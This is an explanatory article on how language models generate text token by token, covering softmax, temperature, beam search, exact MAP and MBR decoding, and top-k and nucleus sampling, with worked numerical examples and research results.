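# Sampling and autoregressive generation: how choosing text one token at a time determines what a language model can write

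## How a language model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule, then picks one piece and adds it to the end, and the network runs again on the longer text. Researchers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input. The decoding rule can simply take the most probable piece every time (greedy decoding), or it can involve a random draw (sampling). The network and the decoding rule together determine which texts can be produced and how often, so the same network can write quite different things under different rules.

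### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. Most models get their tokens from an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes and then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A common word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several. The finished vocabulary has between about ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. Another token, the end-of-text token, stands for no characters, and the text ends when the decoding rule picks it.

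The prefix is all the text so far, including the user's prompt. The network can use only as much of it as fits in its context window, the maximum length it can process. For a given prefix, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) explains that the network compresses the prefix into a list of some thousands of numbers, and that each token has its own list of the same length. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A logit can be any real number, including a negative one, so logits are not yet probabilities.

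The softmax function converts them. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, gave the function its name around 1990, while looking for a way to read the outputs of a classifying network as probabilities. Such outputs must all be positive and must sum to one. The exponential takes care of the first condition and the division of the second, and the ranking of the scores survives both. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2.00, 1.31 and 0.21. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 3.71 and 1.23, which sum to 12.33, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three logits would change nothing, since only the differences matter.

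Softmax computes each token's probability from an exponential, which is never zero. Even unrealistic continuations therefore receive some probability, as Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) note in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*.

How spread out the probabilities are varies a great deal from one prefix to the next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on one token; after "The story begins with", it scatters over thousands. The usual measure of this spread is entropy,

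H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which comes out in bits if the logarithm has base 2. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the entropy is 1.30 bits, against 1.58 for three equal options. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of options, here about 2.5.

### From tokens to whole texts

Next-token probabilities are enough to give every complete text a probability as well. The link is the chain rule of probability theory:

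P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text, the last being the end-of-text token, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact and assumes nothing about language, because any distribution over sequences factors this way. It is also the only practical way to specify such a distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are, by Aboulalaâ's count, roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, too many to store a probability for each. But a program can compute the probability of any one of them from just a hundred next-token distributions, one for each token.

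The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

The probabilities of all finite texts sum to one only if generation is certain to stop eventually. Aboulalaâ, following the mathematical literature, calls a model with this property "tight". A model without it gives some probability to texts that never end. The same string of characters can also come from different token sequences. The tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but other splits decode to identical characters ("cat" might be one token, or "c" followed by "at"), and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. The probability of a string is therefore the sum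 of the probabilities of all its token sequences, as *Broken Tokens?* points out. In practice people usually score only the standard split. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that the resulting figures can sum to less than one because softmax also gives every nonstandard split a nonzero, typically small, share of probability. Below, "text" means a token sequence, which avoids this problem.

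### The generation loop

Generation runs through the same few steps over and over:

1. The network reads the prefix and computes a logit for every token.
2. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
3. The decoding rule may alter these probabilities, and then picks one token.
4. The program appends the token to the prefix. If it was the end-of-text token, the program stops; otherwise it returns to step 1.

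Aboulalaâ compares picking a token at random to throwing a dart at a line. The line has length 1 and is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the token whose piece it hits comes next. A program does this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and finding the piece it falls in. The Gumbel-max trick is an equivalent method that is faster on parallel hardware. It adds a particular kind of random noise to each logit and picks the token with the largest result. Both methods make the random pick after the network has finished its computation, and the random numbers contain no information about language. Two runs on the same prompt produce different text because they draw different random numbers.

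The basic loop has no step for taking a token back. Once a token is in the prefix, every later distribution depends on it, whether it was a good choice or a fluke. The model can write "no, that was wrong" and start again, but the mistake stays in the text.

A tree small enough to work out by hand shows how the local choices add up. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are four possible continuations, with probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. After B there are two, with 0.9 and 0.1. Every text then ends. The chain rule gives the six texts these probabilities:

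| Text | First token | Continuation | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| A4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The probabilities sum to one. The most likely text is B1, even though B is less likely than A as a first token, because A's probability is divided among four continuations and nearly all of B's goes to B1.

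Plain sampling draws each token from the model's own probabilities without altering them. Under this rule, the loop picks A 60% of the time and goes on to A1 in 35% of those cases, so A1 comes out in 21% of runs, exactly its probability in the table. The same holds for the other five texts and for trees of any size, because the chance that the loop produces a given sequence is the product of the chances at each step, and by the chain rule that product is the sequence's probability under the model. The loop therefore samples exactly from the model's distribution over whole texts, even though it chooses only one token at a time. Statisticians call this ancestral sampling, since each token is drawn after its "ancestors". Aboulalaâ notes that it is the only rule in common use with this property, which makes it the right choice for studying the model itself.

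"Exact" here means faithful to the model. A text with a high probability is typical of the model's training data, but it may still be false or badly written. A base model is trained only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. Post-training continues the training on instructions, human preferences or checked answers, which changes the probabilities the loop draws from.

### Temperature

The oldest and simplest way to alter the probabilities is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

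pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one again. At T = 1 nothing changes. With the three tokens from above:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

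At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives the first row. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so square roots replace the squares. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. As T increases towards infinity, all tokens approach equal probability.

The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics. For a physical system in contact with a heat bath, the probability of being in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in suitable units. This is the Boltzmann distribution. Low-energy states dominate at low temperatures, and the differences between states matter less as the temperature rises. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, brought the idea to neural networks. Their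 network consisted of units that were either on or off, and each configuration had an "energy" that measured how badly it violated a set of constraints. A search that only moved to lower energies got stuck in configurations that were better than their neighbours but not good. To avoid this, they let units switch at random, with odds that depended on the change in energy and on "a parameter that acts like temperature". A search that started at a high temperature and cooled gradually found the rough shape of a good solution first and then the details.

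*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) puts the temperature parameter inside the softmax, in the form language models now use, and notes that it is "normally set to 1". The paper used a high temperature for a different purpose, to soften the outputs of a large network so that a small one could learn from them.

In a language model, the negative of the logit corresponds to the energy. The analogy holds for one token at a time but not for whole texts, as *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) stresses, because the formula sets the probability of a token given the earlier ones, whereas the Boltzmann distribution covers complete states of a system. On the toy tree, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.69 as the first token. Text A1 rises from 0.21 to 0.32, while B1 falls from 0.36 to 0.30. At T = 0.25,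 A1 has 0.57 and B1 only 0.16. B1, the likeliest text before cooling, loses its lead because cooling amplifies A's advantage at the first step, where the probabilities don't reflect how thinly A's share will be split at the second. A Boltzmann distribution over the six texts could never reverse their order. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes to the same mismatch the fact that the mean energy of the generated text can rise as the temperature falls, which would not happen in a physical system in equilibrium.

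For years any developer could change a model's temperature, but that is less true of the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out, and some values return an error. These systems still use a decoding rule, but the company chooses it.

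### What "reachable" means

People often say that a model can or cannot write something. This can mean at least three things, and it may be true in one sense but false in another.

A text is *reachable under the model* if the model gives it a probability above zero. With softmax, every finite token sequence is reachable, including gibberish and flawless proofs, so calling a text reachable gives almost no information about it.

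A text is *reachable under the decoding rule* if its probability is still above zero after the rule has altered the distribution. Greedy decoding on the toy tree always writes A1, so the other five texts, including B1, have probability zero. Truncation, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero before the draw, can also remove texts. For example, a rule that dropped every token below 0.15 would remove only B2. Temperature alone removes nothing in principle, because dividing finite logits by a positive number gives finite logits, and softmax turns those into positive probabilities. At T = 0.1, the probability of the third token in the earlier example falls from 0.1 to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one in sixty million draws.

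Hardly anyone would wait for it, which is why a third reading is needed. A text is *reachable in practice* if it is likely to appear in some stated number of draws. If one draw produces it with probability q, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a model produces a text with probability q = 0.001 per draw, the text appears at least once in 100 draws with probability 0.095 and in 1,000 draws with probability 0.63. Reaching 0.95 takes about 3,000 draws. The claim that a model can write a text therefore has no definite meaning without a number of draws, N. The claim also makes more sense for kinds of text than for single texts. A particular hundred-token answer may have a probability near 10⁻³⁰ and will practically never recur, but the set of all correct answers to a question can easily have a probability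 of 0.001 or 0.5. The pass@k score applies the same idea to that set: it is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Small values of q are hard to detect by sampling. When q is far below 1/n, a sample of n draws almost always misses the text, so it can almost never distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about behaviours that only rare inputs trigger, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated draws on one prompt. With q = 0.001, a hundred draws will miss the text about nine times in ten, although ten thousand draws would almost certainly produce it.

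This matters for safety testing, where developers try a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied queries that ask for dangerous chemical and biological information. Repeated sampling showed that many queries that seemed to fail succeeded with a small probability, often under 0.01. Since this probability, q, differs from query to query, they replaced the power with a product over all the queries, giving 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ). The largest values of qᵢ grew regularly enough with the number of queries to extrapolate. From samples of 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast rests on the ten highest scores in the test set, so an unrepresentative set can make it inaccurate.

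## Searching for the most probable text, up to 2020

In the 2010s, much of the work on neural text generation was on machine translation. Researchers who built translation systems wanted to find the single most probable translation, not to sample from the model's distribution. A user needs only one translation, and the most probable one seems the obvious choice. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) defines decoding as the search for it. Searching for the most probable outcome of a distribution, called its mode, is known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding.

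Greedy decoding takes the least compute of any way to look for the most probable text, but on the toy tree it writes A1, with a probability of 0.21, and misses the mode, B1, at 0.36. It can't go back and change A when A's continuations turn out to be weak. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls this the garden-path problem. In open-ended writing, greedy decoding also tends to fall into repetitive loops. Scoring every possible text would find the mode, but there are far too many texts to score.

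### Beam search

Beam search is a compromise that keeps several unfinished texts going at once. Their number, k, is the beam width.

1. Start with an empty output.
2. Extend each unfinished text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. With V tokens this gives up to k × V candidates.
3. Score each candidate by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
4. Keep the k best candidates and drop the rest. A text that already has its end-of-text token stops growing but still competes for a place.
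5. Go back to step 2, unless the best candidate is a finished text. In that case, return it.

With k = 1, this is greedy decoding. With k = 2 on the toy tree, the first round keeps both A (0.6) and B (0.4). The second round scores all six texts and keeps B1 (0.36) and A1 (0.21), and the program returns B1. Width 2 is enough here because the tree has only two first tokens. If two other tokens were more likely than B, B would drop out in the first round and the search would never reach B1. Stahlberg points out that a wider beam can even return a less probable text than greedy decoding does, because prefixes that are more probable for a while can push the greedy prefix out of the beam.

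### Wider beams, worse translations

A wider beam examines more candidates, so it usually finds more probable texts. In older statistical translation systems, this generally improved the translations too. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* tested whether the same held for neural systems, using University of Edinburgh models for eight language pairs. It measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In almost every case, BLEU rose up to a certain width and then fell. The best width was 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian. BLEU fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Length normalization, which divides the model's score for each translation by its length, moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped beyond that. *Breaking the Beam Search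 Curse* (2018) also attributed the drop to length, and put the usual turning point at a width of about 5.

Short texts have an advantage because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams in a multilingual system also produced more output in the wrong language. When the system was supposed to translate French into German but produced French instead, the output was usually close to a copy of the input, with an average BLEU score of 85.3 out of 100 between the two.

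### The empty translation

Beam search is approximate, so these results left open whether the mode itself was bad. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, answered this by finding the mode exactly. Their program first ran an ordinary beam search and took the probability of its output as the score to beat. It then searched the tree depth first, following one prefix as far as it could before trying the next. Adding tokens can only lower a text's probability, so the program could skip every text that began with a prefix below the score to beat. Whenever it found a better complete text, it raised the score to that text's probability. On the toy tree, with B1 setting the score at 0.36, the program would check A's four continuations, find them all below 0.36 and drop them. In a real tree, each cut removes an enormous number of longer texts, which makes exact search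 possible, though too slow for everyday use.

They ran it on all 2,169 English–German sentences of the 2015 news test set from WMT, an annual translation competition:

| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to human translation | Sentences where search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

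For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end-of-text token. For source sentences of over 40 tokens, it was nearly always empty. With three other architectures, it was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of the sentences. Even beam search with a width of 100 failed to find the most probable translation 53.6% of the time, so practical systems had mostly avoided empty translations because their searches missed them.

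Banning the empty string helped little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Fixing the length to that of the human translation worked better. On the 48% of sentences used for this test, exact search then scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search, so choosing more probable translations did not lower quality when the length was right.

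They concluded that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and took this as a sign that the models failed to represent whether a translation conveys the source's content. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) suggested instead that the so-called curse might be a blessing, since beam search gets coherent text out of models whose most probable output is often empty.

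### Why the most probable text can be untypical

Eikema and Aziz (2020) objected in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that a bad mode is poor evidence of a bad model. The mode is the single most probable text, and if it has only a tiny share of the total probability, it reveals little about the rest of the distribution.

A biased coin illustrates this, and Aboulalaâ also uses one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Runs usually have around 90 heads. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 0.13. All sequences with 85 to 95 heads together have a probability of 0.94. In information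 theory, the typical set contains the sequences that make up nearly all the probability. The coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, or 47 bits over 100 tosses, so each typical sequence has a probability of roughly 2⁻⁴⁷. The all-heads sequence is outside the set because its probability is far higher than that.

Long texts behave much like long runs of coin tosses, although tokens, unlike tosses, depend on one another. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The whole good translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The empty string is more probable and can easily be the mode, even though about 999 out of 1,000 samples will contain words.

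Eikema and Aziz looked for this pattern in models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, in both directions. They compared plain samples with human translations on length, word frequencies and word order. The samples matched reasonably well, while beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short. They also drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Depending on the language pair, the samples included the empty string for 2.8% to 33.3% of the sentences, and it appeared 1.2 times on average for those sentences. For 41.5% to 87.3% of the sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The samples included the beam search output for just under half of the German test sentences and for fewer than one in ten of the Nepali and Sinhala ones.

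The claim that the distribution as a whole resembles the data does not imply that a single sample is a good translation. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, the average sample scored below beam search, in one case by 14.4 points.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, and that this takes less noise in the training data when there are more good answers. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten junk texts instead. The probability of a good abstract is divided among 2¹⁰⁰ texts and the probability of junk among only ten, so a junk text is the mode unless the fraction is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, junk could make up almost a third of the data before a junk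 text became the mode.

Their exact searches fit this account. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, had an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions with further training on instructions or chat. When LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single right answer. In a translation model, the probability of the empty string fell as the source sentence grew longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any one good translation. So empty text can be more probable than any other single text, as Stahlberg and Byrne had found, but this is a small flaw in the distribution that rarely shows up in sampling.

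An untypical text can also be better than a typical one. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a set of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A sample from a perfect model of these stories has ten mistakes on average, while the most probable story has none. That story is untypical, like the 100 heads in the coin example, but it is the one the reader wants.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

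Eikema and Aziz recommended choosing a text by using the whole distribution. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws a set of samples and returns the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them:

ŷ = argmax over h of (1/S) Σₛ u(h, yₛ)

Here y₁ to y_S are the samples, h is a candidate from the same set, and the utility function u measures how good h would be if yₛ were the correct answer. BLEU or METEOR can serve as u, with the samples taking the place of human translations. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) describes the method as picking the text at the centre of the cloud of samples.

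On the toy tree, let the utility be 1 for identical texts, 0.5 for different texts with the same first token, and 0 otherwise. With exact probabilities in place of samples, A1 scores 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.405, and B1 scores 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.38. A1 scores higher even though B1 is the mode, because texts that start with A1's first token have 60% of the probability. If only identical texts counted, each text's score would be its probability, and B1 would win. MAP decoding is therefore MBR decoding with a utility that gives no credit for similar texts, which makes little sense for translation, where many different sentences are acceptable. An empty string among the samples does no harm, because it resembles none of the others and so scores low.

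Speech researchers were already using MBR by 2000, with candidates from beam search, but later work found that unbiased samples were better. With 30 samples per sentence, Eikema and Aziz got an average METEOR score of 28.8 for MBR on their test sets, against 28.6 for beam search. MBR scored higher on average for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). The comparison is somewhat biased towards MBR, because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to grade them. Using the human translation to choose the best of the 30 samples would have scored 32.0, so the samples included better translations than either method found.

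MBR also has drawbacks. Comparing every sample with every other takes N² comparisons for N samples. MBR also inherits any bias in the distribution. Jinnai notes that if most samples are too short, the one at the centre will be too. The choice of utility function matters as well. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that BLEU can give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places. They weighted the two directions separately in 12 translation settings and found that the effect of the weights depended mainly on the utility function, and much less on the languages or the dataset.

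### Where search still suits the task

Aboulalaâ reports that beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, but still considers it excellent where the input largely determines the output. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search suits tasks with a fairly predictable output length, which include translation and summarization but not dialogue or stories.

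Even in translation, nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions no longer relied on the model's probability alone, according to *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They generated many candidates and chose among them by an outside measure, either when translating or when preparing training data. The measure was usually MBR or quality estimation. In quality estimation, a separate model grades each candidate against the source sentence without a human translation. Generating the candidates takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 512 per sentence but stopped once the best score levelled off, which made MBR 1.5 to 2.7 times faster with little change in quality.

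Beam search remains the standard in speech recognition, perhaps partly from habit. Jinnai compared it with MBR on several speech recognition models, including OpenAI's Whisper, and MBR made fewer errors in most settings. On clean English recordings, the largest Whisper model got 3.6% of words wrong with a beam of width 20, 3.1% with MBR on four samples and 2.9% with MBR on 64. One exception was a set of recordings with added noise, on which MBR got 56.8% of words wrong and beam search 38.0%.

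Search has a clearer advantage when the output must follow a strict format. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, had small Qwen2.5 models turn 1,034 English questions into database queries, with a grammar that blocked any token that would break the syntax. They compared beam search of width k with drawing k samples and voting on the results of running the queries. Beam search was significantly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With k = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 48.2% right with beam search and 34.8% with sampling. The sampling figures come from a single run on one benchmark. Earlier findings on free-form reasoning were the opposite, with sampling and voting beating beam search. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the difference may arise because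 the grammar removes most of the variety that makes voting useful.

Short factual answers also leave little room for variety. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) used disagreement among several candidate answers to estimate how likely a model was to be wrong. On 200 trivia questions, answers from beam search gave better estimates than sampled answers for all three models tested.

Sampling works better than beam search on reasoning problems that allow many attempts. In preliminary experiments for *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), two variants of beam search designed to give more varied output still did worse than sampling on pass@k. The texts in an ordinary beam often differ by only a word or two, so if one attempt is wrong the others probably are too. Later methods that sharpen the probabilities of whole texts avoid this by still drawing at random but giving more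 weight to probable texts.

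## Top-k and nucleus sampling, 2018 to 2023

Stories and other open-ended texts have no single right version to search for, so researchers generating them switched from search to sampling. But with the models of 2018 and 2019, plain sampling often produced nonsense. Researchers usually addressed this by truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw. Top-k and nucleus sampling are the two best-known truncation rules, and they differ only in how they set the cutoff.

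### The unreliable tail

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At any one step, perhaps a handful or a few hundred make sense. Each of the others has a tiny probability, but there are so many that their total can be substantial. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called these low-probability tokens the "unreliable tail". When they gave GPT-2 a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used plain sampling, it continued with cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". In a text about stranded whales, it mentioned the migration of the "umidauda", an animal that doesn't exist.

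Suppose that bad tokens hold 2% of the probability at every step. The probability that a 200-token text contains none of them is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, and the average text contains four. For 90% of texts to contain none, the bad tokens' share would have to be about 0.05%.

A bad token also stays in the prefix. The model has rarely or never seen such a prefix in training, so its next predictions may be poor too. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains why adding training data fixes this only slowly. Language contains many rare words, and a model has to give many of them some probability to fit its data. A larger dataset covers more of these words but also introduces new ones.

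The size of the tail depends on the model and the text. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) measured it for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on 2,000 samples from a question-answering dataset. Tokens ranked below the top 1,000 together had 0.031% of the probability on average. If those were the only bad tokens, 94% of 200-token texts would avoid them all. But bad tokens can also rank well within the top 1,000, and factual passages are more predictable than stories.

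### Top-k sampling

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained networks on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a given premise. Beam search gave them short, generic sentences, and plain sampling let in very unlikely words. They used top-k sampling instead:

1. Sort the tokens by probability.
2. Keep the k most probable tokens and set the rest to zero.
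3. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Draw the next token from the result.

"Hierarchical Neural Story Generation" (2018) used top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most likely candidates. It set k to 10 and tuned the temperature for each model. Top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding when k is 1, and the same as plain sampling when k is the size of the vocabulary.

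The weakness of top-k sampling is that k stays fixed while the number of sensible tokens changes from step to step. Two simplified distributions show the problem, both with 2% of the probability on bad tokens.

- **Flat**, as after "My name is": 100 names have a probability of 0.0098 each. Tens of thousands of bad tokens share the other 0.02.
- **Peaked**, as after "My name": "is" has 0.90, "'s" has 0.06 and "was" has 0.02. Ten bad tokens have 0.001 each, and tens of thousands more share the last 0.01.

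With k = 10, top-k sampling removes 90 good names from the flat distribution and raises the probability of each remaining name from 0.0098 to 0.1. A model that sampled this way would keep reusing the same few names. In the peaked distribution, the same k keeps the three good tokens and seven bad ones. Together, the bad tokens have 0.7% of the probability after rescaling, so the chance of sampling none of them in 200 such steps is only about 24%. Lowering k to 3 would remove the bad tokens from the peaked distribution but leave only three names in the flat one, while raising it to 100 would keep all the names but also keep 97 bad tokens in the peaked distribution.

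Real distributions differ as much as these. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". After "My name is", the most likely token is "David", with a probability of only 0.011. The top ten tokens there can have at most 11% of the probability between them, so top-k sampling with k = 10 discards at least 89%.

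### Nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues proposed fixing the retained mass instead of the number of tokens. Their rule, nucleus sampling, is also known as top-p sampling:

1. Sort the tokens by probability.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities, until the total reaches p.
3. Keep the tokens counted so far, including the last one, and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide each remaining probability by the total and draw the next token.

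With p = 0.95, the rule keeps 97 names in the flat distribution, because the first 96 add up to only 0.941 and the 97th brings the total to 0.951. Dividing by 0.951 raises each name's probability from 0.0098 to about 0.0103. In the peaked distribution, the rule keeps only "is", which has 0.90, and "'s", which brings the total to 0.96. Dividing by 0.96 gives them probabilities of 0.9375 and 0.0625.

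| Rule | Kept in the flat case | Retained mass | Kept in the peaked case | Retained mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 3 good | 0.029 | 3 good | 0.98 |
| k = 10 | 10 good | 0.098 | 3 good, 7 bad | 0.987 |
| k = 100 | 100 good | 0.98 | 3 good, 97 bad | 0.99 |
| p = 0.95 | 97 good | 0.951 | 2 good | 0.96 |

Nucleus sampling removes every bad token in both cases and keeps nearly all the names. It also drops "was", a sensible word with a probability of 2%, because the probabilities of the two words above it already add up to at least p. Setting p to 0.98 would keep exactly the good tokens, but only because bad tokens hold 2% of the probability in both examples. In a real model, that share is unknown and varies from step to step, so any fixed p will sometimes keep bad tokens and sometimes cut good ones. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures the loss of words that people would have chosen.

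### Combining truncation with temperature

Many systems apply both temperature and truncation. With top-k, the order doesn't matter. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so either order keeps the same k tokens with the same final probabilities.

With top-p, the order of temperature and truncation matters, because temperature changes the cumulative probability that the rule compares with p. The three tokens in the earlier temperature example have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With p = 0.85 and T = 2, truncating first drops the third token, because the first two add up to 0.9. If temperature is applied first, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The first two then add up to only 0.81, so the third token stays and is drawn 19% of the time. At a low temperature, applying temperature first can keep fewer tokens instead. With p = 0.75 and T = 0.5, truncating first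 keeps two tokens, but applying temperature first raises the top token to 0.78, so only that token is kept and the draw is no longer random.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates first by default. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tried both orders on seven open models with school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The choice matters more at high temperatures, where the flattened tail can bring many more tokens within the quota.

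### Comparisons with human text

Holtzman and colleagues tested the rules on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They prompted the model with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each rule. They compared the continuations with human-written text.

One measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Another, Self-BLEU, measures diversity by comparing each generated text with the others, so a lower score means more variety. On both measures, the aim was to score close to human text.

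For each method, 20 people also rated how typical each of 200 texts was. A classifier then labeled texts as human or generated, using only these ratings and the model's probabilities. The resulting score, called HUSE, is close to 1 when the classifier does little better than chance.

| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 0.50 | – |
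| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

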